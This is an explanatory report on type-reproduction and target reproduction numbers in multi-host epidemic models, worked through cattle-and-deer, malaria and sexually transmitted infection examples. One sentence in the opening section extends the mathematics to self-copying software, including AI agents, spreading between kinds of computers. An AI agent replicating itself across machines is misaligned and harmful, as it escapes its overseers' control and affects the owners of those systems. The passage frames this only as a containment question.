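# Type-reproduction and target reproduction numbers: how much control on one kind of host stops spread among all

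## Several kinds of host, and why R0 misjudges control of one

Epidemiologists use the type-reproduction number and the target reproduction number to work out how much transmission a control programme must block when it can act on only part of a system, such as one of several species that share an infection, or one route of infection between them. *A new method for estimating the effort required to control an infectious disease* (Roberts and Heesterbeek, 2003) introduced the type-reproduction number. *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control targeting contacts between types* (Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche, 2013) generalised it into the target reproduction number. Both papers start from the older and much better-known basic reproduction number, R0, which is a good guide to control when a programme protects all hosts alike but a poor one when it protects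 only some.

The question came out of practical disease control. Shuai and colleagues mention programmes that attack vectors (the insects or ticks that carry an infection from host to host), cull infected wildlife, or vaccinate domestic animals while wild ones go on harbouring the disease. A veterinary service may be able to vaccinate every cow in a district but none of the deer. Roberts and Heesterbeek wanted to know how much control is enough in such a case, and which hosts form a reservoir, meaning that they can sustain the infection without the others. They argued that R0 alone answers neither question. The mathematics does not require the hosts to be alive, so one can also ask whether protecting one kind of computer would be enough to stop software, including AI agents, that copies itself between several kinds.

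### One kind of host

R0 is the average number of new cases that one infected individual causes when everybody else is still susceptible. In the simplest models it is the rate at which an infected person infects others multiplied by how long that person stays infectious, so infecting 0.3 people a day for five days gives an R0 of 1.5. Cases multiply if R0 is above 1, and a newly introduced infection dies out if it is below 1.

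If a perfect vaccine protects a fraction p of the population, a case that would have infected R0 others infects only (1 - p) × R0. This number is below 1 when p is greater than 1 - 1/R0, the usual threshold for herd immunity. *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* (van den Driessche, 2017) lists R0 estimates of 4.5 for smallpox in the Indian subcontinent and 14.5 for measles in Ghana, which give thresholds of about 78 and 93 per cent. The derivation assumes that all hosts are alike and that the vaccine reaches them evenly.

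### Counting cases by host type

Many infections break the first of those assumptions. A host type is a class of hosts that catch and pass on the infection in the same way, such as a species, a sex or an age group. A host's type depends on its condition at the moment of infection, as Roberts (2007) explains in *The pluses and minuses of R0*, using a model of an infection that some people carry for years. People who catch it by contact and later become carriers are all of one type, because their infections began in the same way. Babies who are carriers from birth are a second type, although they belong to the same species.

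With several types of host, a single count of new cases per case is not enough, because it matters which type infects which. The next-generation matrix, K, records this. Its entry in row i and column j is the average number of new type-i cases that one type-j case causes when nearly all hosts are uninfected. This report uses one small example throughout, with invented numbers, in which type 1 might be cattle and type 2 deer.

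| | Caused by one type-1 case | Caused by one type-2 case |
|---|---|---|
| New type-1 cases | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New type-2 cases | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first column shows that an infected cow causes 0.5 cases in cattle and 0.6 in deer, 1.1 in all. An infected deer causes 1.2 in all. The first row shows how many cases in cattle come from each species, so a vaccine that makes cattle harder to infect shrinks the whole row, whereas a drug that makes infected cattle less contagious shrinks the first column. The diagonal entries, 0.5 and 0.4, are both below 1, so neither species could sustain the infection by itself. Whether the two can sustain it together depends on how much they infect each other.

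### Following the generations

Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, recommend thinking of each new infection as a birth. The first case is generation zero, the cases it causes directly are generation one, and so on. Multiplying the numbers of cases in one generation by the matrix K gives the numbers in the next.

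Take one infected cow. Generation one consists of 0.5 cattle and 0.6 deer (fractions are harmless here, since these are averages over many imagined outbreaks). Those 0.5 cattle cause 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 new cases in cattle, and the 0.6 deer cause 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 more, which makes 0.73. The same sum for deer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.54. Carrying on in this way:

| Generation | Type 1 | Type 2 | Total | Growth on the previous generation |
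|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.540 | 1.270 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 0.797 | 0.654 | 1.451 | 1.143 |
| 4 | 0.922 | 0.740 | 1.662 | 1.145 |
| 5 | 1.053 | 0.849 | 1.902 | 1.145 |

The growth factor fluctuates at first and then settles. If the outbreak starts with one infected deer, the factor runs 1.200, 1.133, 1.147, 1.144 and settles at the same value. The mix of cases also settles, at about 55 per cent cattle and 45 per cent deer, and the average of 1.1 and 1.2 weighted by those shares is 1.145. R0 is usually defined as the number of cases caused by a "typical" infected individual. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz, who proposed the matrix approach in 1990, needed that word because no single host type is typical. A typical case is an average over the host types, weighted by the proportions the outbreak settles into.

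Nobody has to iterate by hand to find the number. An eigenvalue of K is a factor by which K multiplies some particular mix of cases without changing the mix's proportions, and the spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. R0 is the spectral radius of K. For a table with two rows and two columns, Diekmann and colleagues give the formula

R0 = ½ × (trace + √(trace² - 4 × determinant)),

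where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, here 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and the determinant is 0.5 × 0.4 - 0.8 × 0.6 = -0.28. The square root is √1.93, or 1.389, and R0 comes to 1.14 (1.1446 to four places).

The other eigenvalue is -0.245. Any starting mix is a sum of two parts, one of which K multiplies by 1.145 each generation and the other by -0.245. The second part contains a negative number of animals, so it is only a mathematical device. After four generations it is down to 0.4 per cent of its original size, which is why the wobble in the table disappears so fast. Brouwer, in *A linear algebraic approach to understanding the basic reproduction number*, makes the same argument for tables of any size. The starting conditions affect the first few generations, and the largest eigenvalue determines what happens after that.

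R0 measures growth per generation, not per day, so it does not by itself determine how fast an infection spreads. An infection with a high R0 and a long gap between generations can spread more slowly in calendar time than one with a low R0 and a short gap. Diekmann and colleagues prove only that cases grow exponentially in real time exactly when R0 is above 1.

What follows depends on whether K is irreducible, meaning that infection can get from every host type to every other, directly or through intermediates. Shuai and colleagues picture the matrix as a set of points, one for each host type, with an arrow from j to i wherever the entry in row i and column j is positive. K is irreducible if the arrows lead from any point to any other. The matrix for cattle and deer is irreducible because 0.8 and 0.6 are both positive. When K is irreducible, all host types share the same long-run growth factor,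 so the infection cannot die out for good in the deer while it grows in the cattle.

One of Brouwer's example matrices fails the test. Its first row is 0.8 and 1.6, and its second row is 0 and 0.4. The zero means that type-1 cases never infect type-2 hosts. R0 is 0.8, so the infection dies out, even though one type-2 case causes two new cases on average. Successive generations from that case total 2, 2.08, 1.86 and 1.56, and they keep shrinking because type-2 cases mostly infect type-1 hosts, among whom the infection shrinks by a fifth each generation.

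### Equal control on every host type

If a programme blocks the same fraction v of every entry in K (cattle to cattle, cattle to deer, deer to cattle and deer to deer), the growth factor per generation falls from R0 to (1 - v) × R0. This is below 1 when v exceeds 1 - 1/R0, so the herd-immunity rule holds for any number of host types as long as control is equal. For the cattle and deer, the required fraction is 1 - 1/1.1446, or 12.6 per cent.

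This threshold applies while an infection is still rare. Pushing R0 below 1 prevents a new introduction from taking off, but clearing an infection that is already widespread can take more. Roberts works through several models in which the infection persists with R0 under 1, for instance because hosts are easier to infect after recovery, or because transmission rises more than proportionally with the number of cases. Van den Driessche adds imperfect vaccines as another cause. Any required fraction derived from K may therefore be too small to clear an established infection.

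### Protecting people but not mosquitoes

The rule fails most plainly for infections such as malaria or dengue, which pass from people to mosquitoes and back but, in the basic models, never from person to person or from mosquito to mosquito. Let people be type 1 and mosquitoes type 2. Both diagonal entries of K are zero. What remains is k12, the number of people one infected mosquito infects, and k21, the number of mosquitoes that become infected from one infected person, and the spectral radius is

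R0 = √(k12 × k21).

Suppose each infected mosquito infects 0.5 people on average and each infected person infects 8 mosquitoes. Then R0 = √(8 × 0.5) = 2. Starting from one infected person, successive generations contain 8 mosquitoes, 4 people, 32 mosquitoes and 16 people. The growth factor keeps alternating between 8 and 0.5, but cases among people multiply by 4 every two generations, so the average growth per generation is 2.

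A health ministry that applied the usual rule would vaccinate 1 - 1/2, or 50 per cent, of people. Each mosquito would then infect 0.25 people instead of 0.5, so one infected person would lead, through 8 mosquitoes, to 2 more, and the epidemic would keep doubling with every round trip. To stop the growth, the ministry has to cut the number of new human cases per infected person from 4 to 1, which means protecting 75 per cent of people. In general the required fraction is 1 - 1/R0², a result that Roberts draws from his work with Heesterbeek. Fifty per cent would be enough if the programme blocked half of the infections of mosquitoes as well as half of the infections of people, because together these would cut transmission over the round trip to a quarter.

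Roberts calls it strange to take a geometric mean of a number of people and a number of mosquitoes, though he accepts that the result is a valid threshold. He also notes that authors of two-host models have been inconsistent about which expression they call R0. The square root equals 1 exactly when the plain product does, so either can predict whether an outbreak can start. The difference matters a good deal for planning control, and anyone who calculates 1 − 1/R0 from a published R0 for a mosquito-borne infection first needs to know whether the author took the root.

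### No general correction

Squaring R0 gives the correct control threshold only in some cases. Roberts extends the two-host model to a sexually transmitted infection with three groups: men, a small group of women at high risk, and all other women. Transmission runs only between men and women, so every chain goes from men to one of the groups of women and back. Suppose, for illustration, that one infected man leads to 3 further infected men through the high-risk group and 0.5 through the other women. Then R0 = √3.5 = 1.87. Under the ordinary rule, a clinic would need to protect 47 per cent of the high-risk group, and under the squared rule 71 per cent. The true figure is 83 per cent, because protecting high-risk women does not reduce the 0.5 infected through the other women, so the 3 must fall to 0.5 to bring the total down to 1.

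In all these cases, R0 is an average over all the host types, and a programme that acts on one type changes only some of what goes into the average. R0 therefore always underestimates the control needed. Cutting every entry of an irreducible K by a fraction 1 - 1/R0 brings growth to exactly 1, so making that cut in only some entries must leave growth above 1. Shuai and colleagues prove more generally that whenever R0 is above 1, the reproduction number for any smaller set of targeted entries is larger than R0, so those entries must be cut by more than 1 - 1/R0.

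The same shortfall occurs with the cattle and deer, on a smaller scale. Vaccinating 12.6 per cent of the cattle and none of the deer multiplies the first row of K by 0.874, to 0.437 and 0.699, and leaves the second row unchanged. The spectral radius of the new table is 1.07, so the outbreak continues in both species, a little more slowly. To find the fraction of cattle to vaccinate to stop it, the veterinary service needs the average number of cattle that one infected cow infects, either directly or through chains of deer. Roberts and Heesterbeek defined this quantity.

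## The type-reproduction number

The veterinary service needs the type-reproduction number, which is the average number of type-1 cases that descend from one type-1 case with no other type-1 case in between. Roberts and Heesterbeek described it in 2003 as a threshold similar in concept to R0, except that it "singles out particular host types". They proposed the name in *The type-reproduction number T in models for infectious disease control* (Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2007). The symbol is T followed by the number of the host type, so T1 refers to the cattle and T2 to the deer.

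Roberts defines T as the number of "secondary infections" of type 1 that one type-1 case leads to when all other hosts are still susceptible. Epidemiologists normally use "secondary" only for direct infections, but here it also covers a cow infected by a deer whose own infection traces back to the first cow. The count stops at the next cow along each chain of infections, and the cattle that cow infects belong to its own count. Without that rule, the total for any growing outbreak would be infinite.

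### From one cow to the next

One infected cow infects 0.5 cattle directly. It also infects 0.6 deer, each of which infects 0.8 cattle, adding 0.48. Those deer infect 0.24 more deer, which add another 0.192 cattle, and so on through longer chains of deer.

| Deer between the two cows | Calculation | Cattle infected | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.980 |
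| 2 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.192 | 1.172 |
| 3 | 0.6 × 0.4² × 0.8 | 0.077 | 1.249 |
| 4 | 0.6 × 0.4³ × 0.8 | 0.031 | 1.280 |
| Any number | | | 1.300 |

Each extra deer in the chain multiplies the contribution by 0.4, the number of deer that one deer infects. The sum 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + ... equals 1/(1 - 0.4), or about 1.667, which is the average size of the cluster that starts from one infected deer, including that deer. The cow infects 0.6 deer, which leads on average to 0.6 × 1.667 = 1 infected deer before the infection gets back to cattle. That one deer infects 0.8 cattle, and adding the 0.5 that the cow infects directly gives T1 = 1.3.

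In symbols, for any two host types,

T1 = k11 + k12 × k21 / (1 - k22),

as long as k22 is below 1, so that deer alone cannot keep the infection going. Shuai and colleagues write out the same series and draw it as a tree, with one path from type 1 back to type 1 for each term.

The service therefore has to vaccinate 1 - 1/T1 = 1 - 1/1.3, or 23.1 per cent, of cattle, nearly twice the 12.6 per cent calculated from R0.

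Exchanging the roles of the two species gives T2 = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 / (1 - 0.5) = 1.36, so a programme that vaccinated only deer would have to reach 26.5 per cent of them. Deer need higher coverage than cattle even though an infected deer causes more cases than an infected cow (1.2 against 1.1), because vaccinating one species leaves transmission within the other untouched. Each infected cow still infects 0.5 other cattle if only deer are vaccinated, while each infected deer infects only 0.4 other deer if only cattle are vaccinated. Rearranging the formula shows that, for any two host types, when R0 is above 1 and control of either type could work, the type with more transmission within it needs the smaller fraction controlled.

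### Any number of host types

With three or more host types, the chains can pass among all the uncontrolled types before they return to type 1, and we use matrices to track them. The column vector e has a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere, and represents one type-1 case. The row vector e' has the same entries, and multiplying by it on the left picks out the type-1 entry. The identity matrix I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The matrix P has a single 1, in the first row and first column, and zeros elsewhere. PK is therefore the first row of K with zeros below, and (I - P)K is K with its first row set to zero.

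The derivation then follows the cow's descendants generation by generation:

1. The first generation is Ke, and the number of cattle in it is e'Ke, here 0.5. Count these cattle and follow them no further.
2. What remains is (I - P)Ke, here 0.6 deer.
3. The cases that these deer cause are K(I - P)Ke. The number of cattle among them is e'K(I - P)Ke, here 0.48. Count these cattle too, drop them, and carry on with the deer.

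Adding up the cattle from all generations gives

T1 = e'K [I + (I - P)K + ((I - P)K)² + ...] e = e'K (I - (I - P)K)⁻¹ e.

The exponent -1 denotes the matrix inverse, and the last step uses the matrix version of 1 + x + x² + ... = 1/(1 - x). For the cattle and deer, the first column of the inverse is (1, 1), representing the original cow and the one deer it leads to on average. Multiplying the first row of K by this column gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.3 again.

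Roberts applies the formula to his model of men, a small group of women at high risk, and all other women. In the earlier illustration, one infected man led to 3 further infected men through the high-risk group and 0.5 through the other women. One infected high-risk woman likewise leads to 3 further infected high-risk women through chains that include only one man. Longer chains pass from that man to one of the other women and then to another man, and each such detour multiplies the contribution by 0.5. The type-reproduction number for high-risk women is therefore 3/(1 - 0.5) = 6. Stopping the spread by protecting only these women requires protecting more than 1 - 1/6, or 83 per cent, of them, a threshold that cannot be calculated from R0 or its square alone.

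The formula also works for the carrier model described earlier, with people infected by contact as type 1 and babies who are carriers from birth as type 2. Suppose a vaccine prevents infection by contact but does nothing for the baby of a carrier. An infected person infects a others in the first stage of the illness and then becomes a carrier with probability r. A carrier infects s people by contact and has h babies who are themselves carriers. Putting these quantities into the formula and simplifying gives

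T1 = a + r × s / (1 - h).

The factor 1/(1 - h) is the size of the family line of carriers that starts from one carrier. Roberts notes that h is always below 1, so the line dies out without contact transmission. With invented values of a = 0.9, r = 0.1, s = 5 and h = 0.2, T1 is 1.525 and the vaccine has to reach 34 per cent of people. R0 is 1.478, which would give a target of 32 per cent. The two targets are close because very little transmission escapes the vaccine.

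### Vaccinating cattle or treating them

Vaccinating hosts of one type to make them harder to infect is susceptibility control. Using drugs or prompt isolation to make infected hosts of one type transmit less is infectivity control. Van den Driessche explains that susceptibility control changes one row of K, and infectivity control changes one column.

Protecting cattle from infection and making infected cattle less infectious require the same fractional reduction when only one is used. Every chain in the table above leaves a cow once and arrives at a cow once. In the term 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, the factor 0.6 is in the first column of K because a cow did the infecting, and 0.8 is in the first row because a cow caught the infection. The factor 0.4 is in neither, and the direct term, 0.5, is in both. A vaccine that protects a fraction v of the cattle therefore multiplies exactly one factor in every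 term by 1 - v, and so does a drug that cuts the infectiousness of infected cattle by a fraction v. In both cases T1 becomes (1 - v) × T1, which is below 1 when v is more than 1 - 1/T1. A programme that did both would reduce every term twice. In an erratum to their 2013 paper, Shuai and colleagues credit Moon, Shuai and van den Driessche (2014) with the general proof that a row and its matching column give the same T.

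To check the result, divide the first row of K by 1.3:

| | Caused by one cow | Caused by one deer |
|---|---|---|
| New cases in cattle | 0.385 | 0.615 |
| New cases in deer | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A generation of 100 infected cattle and 100 infected deer now causes 38.5 + 61.5 = 100 cases in cattle and 60 + 40 = 100 in deer, so it exactly replaces itself. For an irreducible matrix, a mix that includes every host type and keeps its proportions is always an eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, so the spectral radius is 1. The formula for R0 from the trace and determinant also gives ½ × (0.785 + 1.215) = 1. Shuai and colleagues prove that the same kind of division works for any set of entries that a programme targets.

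Dividing the first column by 1.3 gives 0.385 and 0.8 in the first row and 0.462 and 0.4 in the second. The spectral radius is again 1, but the mix of infections that stays the same from one generation to the next is now 130 cattle to 100 deer. A drug that makes cattle less contagious does not keep them from catching the infection, so at the threshold more cattle fall ill for every infected deer than under the vaccine. The farmer might care about this even though the required fraction is the same for both.

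Treatment often works by shortening an infection, and Roberts gives the condition for that case in terms of rates. If infected hosts of the targeted type recover at rate g and a programme treats them at an additional rate q, their average infectious period and T both fall to g/(g + q) of their former values. Spread stops when q/g exceeds T - 1. For the cattle, with a T1 of 1.3, an average infectious period of 13 days would have to fall below 10 days. For the high-risk women, with a T of 6, an average infectious period of one year would have to fall below two months.

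### Why T and R0 reach 1 together

T1 and R0 both describe the same outbreak, and a simple equation connects them. Write f1 for the number of cattle that one cow infects directly, f2 for the number infected through one deer, f3 through two deer, and so on. From the table, these are 0.5, 0.48, 0.192 and so on, and by definition

T1 = f1 + f2 + f3 + ...

Once an outbreak has settled into steady growth, the number of infected cattle multiplies by R0 in each generation. Each infected cow today has a nearest ancestor among the cattle, which may be one generation back, or two, or more. There were fewer infected cattle two generations ago than one generation ago if the outbreak is growing, so the longer chains started from fewer cows. Allowing for this gives

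R0 = f1 + f2/R0 + f3/R0² + ...

With the running example, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.419 + 0.147 + 0.051 + ..., which adds up to 1.145.

The only difference between the two sums is that powers of R0 divide the terms for the longer chains. If R0 is 1, the divisions change nothing and T1 is also 1. If R0 is above 1, the divisions make the terms smaller, so T1 must be larger than R0. When R0 is below 1, they make the terms larger, and T1 must be smaller than R0. These three cases cover every possibility, and it follows that T1 is below 1 exactly when R0 is. (If cattle infected only cattle, f1 would be the only term that mattered and the two numbers would be identical, as they are for any infection with a single host type.)

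The equation also explains the size of the gap. R0 measures growth over one generation, whereas T1 measures growth from one cow to the next, however many generations that takes. In the running example, the average chain takes almost exactly two generations, and 1.145² is 1.31, close to the T1 of 1.3. With malaria or dengue, every chain from person to person passes through one mosquito and takes exactly two generations, so T is exactly R0². The invented figures used earlier have an R0 of 2, so T is 4 and the required fraction is 75 per cent. Roberts points out that T has the same value for mosquitoes. It is a number of people per infected person, or of mosquitoes per infected mosquito, so it avoids the average of people and mosquitoes that he disliked in R0.

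### Several host types at once

When a programme targets several host types but not all of them, P has a 1 on the diagonal for each targeted type, and PK(I - (I - P)K)⁻¹ reduces to a smaller next-generation matrix for the targeted types alone. Its entry in row i and column j is the average number of type-i cases that descend from one type-j case with no other targeted case in between. Because no single targeted type is typical, T is the spectral radius of this matrix, just as R0 is the spectral radius of K. If the same fraction of every targeted type is protected, the required fraction is again 1 - 1/T.

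Take a clinic that can vaccinate all women but no men. Suppose that one infected man infects 1 high-risk woman and 1 other woman, that an infected high-risk woman infects 3 men, and that any other infected woman infects 0.5. These figures fit the earlier illustration. The matrix for the two groups of women is:

| | Descended from one high-risk woman | Descended from one other woman |
|---|---|---|
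| High-risk women | 3 | 0.5 |
| Other women | 3 | 0.5 |

Infected women settle into equal numbers from each group, so the type-reproduction number for all women is the average of 6 and 1, which is 3.5. The required fraction is 1 - 1/3.5, or 71 per cent of all women. Squaring R0 gave the same figure, which was wrong for a programme confined to the high-risk group but is right for all women, because every chain from one woman to the next goes through exactly one man.

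Shuai and colleagues show that when R0 is above 1, adding types to the programme always lowers T. If the programme targets every type, P equals I, the matrix reduces to K, and T is R0. A larger programme needs to protect a smaller percentage, but of a larger group. If high-risk women are 5 per cent of all women, protecting 83 per cent of them means vaccinating about 4 per cent of all women, compared with 71 per cent under the programme that covers everyone equally.

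### What T adds, and what it does not

One can find the required fraction numerically from K, without T, by recalculating the spectral radius for increasing levels of vaccination until it drops to 1. For the cattle, the two approaches compare as follows.

| Cattle vaccinated | R0 under the programme | T1 under the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.145 | 1.30 |
| 10% | 1.083 | 1.17 |
| 20% | 1.020 | 1.04 |
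| 23.1% | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.955 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 0.821 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 0.400 | 0.00 |

Both columns reach 1 at the same level of vaccination, as they must. T1 falls in a straight line, so its starting value is enough to calculate all the others, whereas R0 falls along a curve, and its starting value of 1.145 is not enough to find where it reaches 1. Roberts makes this comparison for the high-risk women. Under vaccination, their T is (1 - v) × 6, while R0 is √((1 - v) × 3 + 0.5), which makes the required v harder to see.

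The advantage grows with the number of host types. When a programme targets one type, T is always a ratio of sums and products of the entries of K. No general formula of this kind exists, even with roots, for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with five or more rows. An explicit formula lets a planner see which quantities matter. For example, T1 = k11 + k12 × k21/(1 - k22) shows that transmission among deer, k22, has a much greater effect on T1 as it approaches 1.

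T can also be calculated partway through a programme. With 10 per cent of the cattle vaccinated, T1 is 1.17, so the service still has to vaccinate 1 - 1/1.17, or 14.5 per cent, of the unvaccinated cattle.

T does not replace R0 as a description of the outbreak. If every cow is vaccinated, T1 is zero, but the outbreak does not end at once, because each generation of infections in deer is still 0.4 times the size of the last. A disease with a T of 4 is also not necessarily growing faster than one with a T of 3, since the chains of infection counted in each may differ in length. The same outbreak has T1 = 1.3, T2 = 1.36 and R0 = 1.145. Four years after he helped to introduce T, Roberts still called R0 the most useful single quantity to calculate when modelling an infection.

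Any error in K also affects T, including errors about hosts that the programme does not target. If each infected deer actually infects 0.5 other deer instead of 0.4, T1 rises to 1.46 and the required fraction of cattle rises from 23.1 to 31.5 per cent. A veterinary service probably knows much less about transmission among wild deer than among cattle.

T also does not account for how many hosts there are to protect. Suppose the district has 10,000 cattle and 2,000 deer. Vaccinating 23.1 per cent of the cattle takes about 2,310 doses, whereas vaccinating 26.5 per cent of the deer takes about 530. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* compares epidemic controls aimed at different groups of people by multiplying the required fraction for each group by that group's share of the population. On this measure, the cattle programme covers 19 per cent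 of all the cattle and deer in the district, and the deer programme covers 4 per cent. The service would still have to weigh the price of vaccinating a wild deer against that of vaccinating a cow in a barn.

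## Limits of controlling one host type

The formula T1 = k11 + k12 × k21 / (1 - k22) holds only while k22 is below 1, so vaccinating cattle can stop the infection only if deer cannot sustain it by themselves. If k22 is 1.2, the cluster of cases that starts from one deer has an average size of 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + ..., which grows without limit. A cow that infects deer then leads, on average, to an unlimited number of cattle infections, so T1 has no finite value.

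The formula is not valid when k22 is 1.2, where it gives 0.5 + 0.48 / (1 - 1.2) = -1.9. A planner who read this as "below 1" would wrongly conclude that the outbreak was already under control, so the first step is to check that k22 is below 1.

Vaccinating every cow does not stop the infection spreading among deer. It removes all infections of cattle from K, but cases in deer still grow from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44 in successive generations, and reach about 6 after ten. Any cow the programme misses is exposed to a growing number of infected deer.

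Field data can reveal the problem. With k22 at 1.2, the running total for T1 is 0.98 for chains with up to one deer, 1.56 with up to two, 2.25 with up to three and 3.08 with up to four, and it grows without limit. For this reason, *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers* treats a one-species estimate that rises with longer observation as a sign that the other species may be sustaining the infection alone.

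### Several uncontrolled types

With more than two host types, the condition applies to all the uncontrolled types together. Control can work only if the matrix left after setting the targeted entries of K to zero has a spectral radius below 1. In the general formula for T1, this matrix is (I - P)K, and the series of its powers converges only under this condition. For the cattle and deer, its spectral radius is 0.4.

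Controlling one host type can fail even if none of the other types can sustain the infection alone. Suppose the district also has wild boar, and one infected deer infects 0.4 deer and 0.6 boar, while one infected boar infects 0.5 boar and 0.6 deer. Neither species can sustain the infection alone, but together they can, because the table for the two of them has a spectral radius of 1.05. Vaccinating all the cattle would therefore not stop the spread.

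If deer and boar could infect each other only through cattle, the spectral radius of the remainder would be 0.5 and a cattle vaccine could work. *Exclusion of Generalist Pathogens in Multi-host Communities* (Greenman and Hoyle, 2008) draws the same contrast between networks of three species. When a species that can sustain the infection alone is the only link between the other two, controlling that species is sufficient. When it is at one end of a chain, the other two are in contact and may keep the infection going, so a second species may need control.

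### Close to the limit

The difficulty of the task rises steeply before it becomes impossible. In the table below, only transmission among deer changes.

| Deer infected by one deer (k22) | Average cluster from one deer | T1 | Cattle to vaccinate | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.3 | 23% | 1.14 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 2.1 | 52% | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 | 81% | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 48.5 | 98% | 1.48 |
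| 1 | unlimited | undefined | impossible | 1.49 |

R0 gives almost no warning. It rises from 1.48 to 1.49 over the last step, while the programme goes from very demanding to hopeless.

When k22, the transmission among deer, is close to 1, it has the largest effect on the fraction of cattle that must be vaccinated. If k22 is 0.95 instead of 0.9, T1 rises from 5.3 to 10.1 and the required fraction rises from 81 to 90 per cent. An error of the same size in k11, the transmission among cattle, changes the required fraction by only 0.2 percentage points. A veterinary service with a limited research budget would therefore do better to study transmission among deer than among cattle.

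### Reservoirs

The method of Roberts and Heesterbeek uses the existence condition to identify reservoirs. If T does not exist, the uncontrolled types can sustain the infection without the controlled type, and so form a reservoir.

Greenman and Hoyle describe three cases for two species. If both can sustain the infection alone, a programme has to control both. If only cattle can, controlling cattle is enough, and controlling deer alone cannot stop the spread. With k11 at 1.2 and k22 at 0.4, for example, T1 is 2 and T2 does not exist. If neither species can sustain the infection alone but the two can together, as in the running example, controlling either one can stop the spread. For any number of species, they conclude that a programme must control every species that is a reservoir by itself, and sometimes others too.

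Epidemiologists also use "reservoir" more broadly. *Identifying Reservoirs of Infection* (2002) defines a reservoir relative to a "target population", the population that people want to protect. This may differ from the population they control, as when a health service vaccinates dogs to protect people. On this definition, a reservoir is one or more connected populations or environments that can maintain the pathogen permanently.

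Even with a reproduction number above 1, an infection eventually dies out by chance in a population smaller than the critical community size, because too few hosts are infected at any one time. With k22 at 1.2, an outbreak in an isolated herd of 2,000 deer would infect about 630 of them and then end, assuming that the deer mix evenly and stay immune after recovery. T1 would be undefined for this herd, because K describes only the start of an outbreak, but the herd might be too small to sustain the infection permanently.

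Contacts between wild animals are hard to observe, and so is the reservoir. Nishiura (2009) looked for the reservoir of influenza A among migratory waterbirds, using the proportion infected in each of five types of bird. A group counted as the reservoir if it could sustain the virus alone and the remaining birds could not. Under each of four assumptions about who mixes with whom, the likely reservoir was mallards and other dabbling ducks.

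Even where T exists, the required reduction in susceptible hosts may be unachievable. Greenman and Hoyle give a formula for a vaccine that wears off. Vaccinating a fraction p of animals at birth reduces the number of susceptible animals by a fraction p / (1 + γ/b), where γ is the rate at which animals lose immunity and b is their natural death rate. If immunity and a cow's life both last five years on average, vaccinating every calf reduces the number of susceptible cattle by only half. This is enough if the required reduction is 23 per cent, but not if it is 81 per cent.

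Controlling one host type can also change whether the remaining hosts can sustain the infection. Roberts and Heesterbeek (2021), in *Infection dynamics in ecosystems*, modelled squirrel pox, a virus that kills red squirrels but leaves grey squirrels unharmed. With their main parameter values, the greys could always sustain the virus alone. Whether the reds could do so depended on how well the forest suited them, measured by the density reds would reach without greys as a percentage of the density greys would reach without reds. Between 90 and 95 per cent, the reds could not sustain the virus while competing with greys, but they could if the greys disappeared, because there would then be more reds. At 93 per cent, one infected red squirrel would infect 1.03 others on average after the greys had gone.

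T for grey squirrels would exist in such a forest, but if a wildlife service removed the greys, the virus would persist among the reds. Vaccinating the greys would avoid this problem because the reds would face the same competition as before. The calculation of T holds the untargeted entries of K fixed, but they may also change through displacement, when infection attempts blocked on one host type land on another.

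### Temporary growth

Once T is below 1, an infection that is still rare declines in the long run, but it may grow first. In the earlier mosquito-borne example, each infected person infects 8 mosquitoes and, before vaccination, each infected mosquito infects 0.5 people. If a vaccine protects 80 per cent of people, T falls to 0.8 and R0 to 0.89, so the infection will die out. But one infected person still infects 8 mosquitoes, so the number of infections rises eightfold in the first generation. Those mosquitoes then infect 0.8 people, who infect 6.4 mosquitoes.

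R0 does not reflect this rise because it describes growth only after the mix of host types has settled. The total can rise from one generation to the next whenever some column of K adds up to more than 1. Vaccinating people does not change the 8 in the first column, so the health ministry could prevent the rise only by blocking at least seven-eighths of mosquito infections. Whether that is worth doing depends on whether the ministry is counting all infections or only human cases, which fall from the start in this example.

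Temporary growth can also occur with a single host type, because infections overlap in time. If each case causes 0.8 new cases on its third day and recovers on its tenth, one case becomes 1.8 on day three, 2.44 on day six and 2.95 on day nine, before the first patient recovers. The number of people infected at once nearly triples even though the reproduction number is below 1.

Mari, Trevisin and Rinaldo (2025), in *Sufficient reproduction numbers to prevent recurrent epidemics*, calculated how low the reproduction number must be to rule out temporary outbreaks. The thresholds ranged from 0.10 for rubella to 0.51 for MERS among respiratory viruses, and were all below 0.3 for tick-borne infections. Meeting these thresholds raises the share of the population that a programme must cover from 72 to 93 per cent for the original strain of SARS-CoV-2, and from 39 to 98 per cent for tick-borne encephalitis.

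These are sufficient conditions, and a health service that can tolerate a small, short-lived cluster need not meet them. However, Mari, Casagrandi and colleagues (2021) found a long period in the COVID-19 epidemic when the reproduction number was below 1 but flare-ups were still possible, well before the large rebound that autumn. Gatto (2025) warns that such a temporary epidemic can be large enough to kill many people.

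### Persistence below the threshold

The persistence of an infection with R0 below 1 is usually called backward bifurcation. *The Failure of R0* (Li, Blakeley and Smith?, 2011) describes the pattern (the question mark is part of the surname). Below some lower critical value of R0, the infection always dies out. Between that value and 1, the outcome depends on how many hosts are infected at the start.

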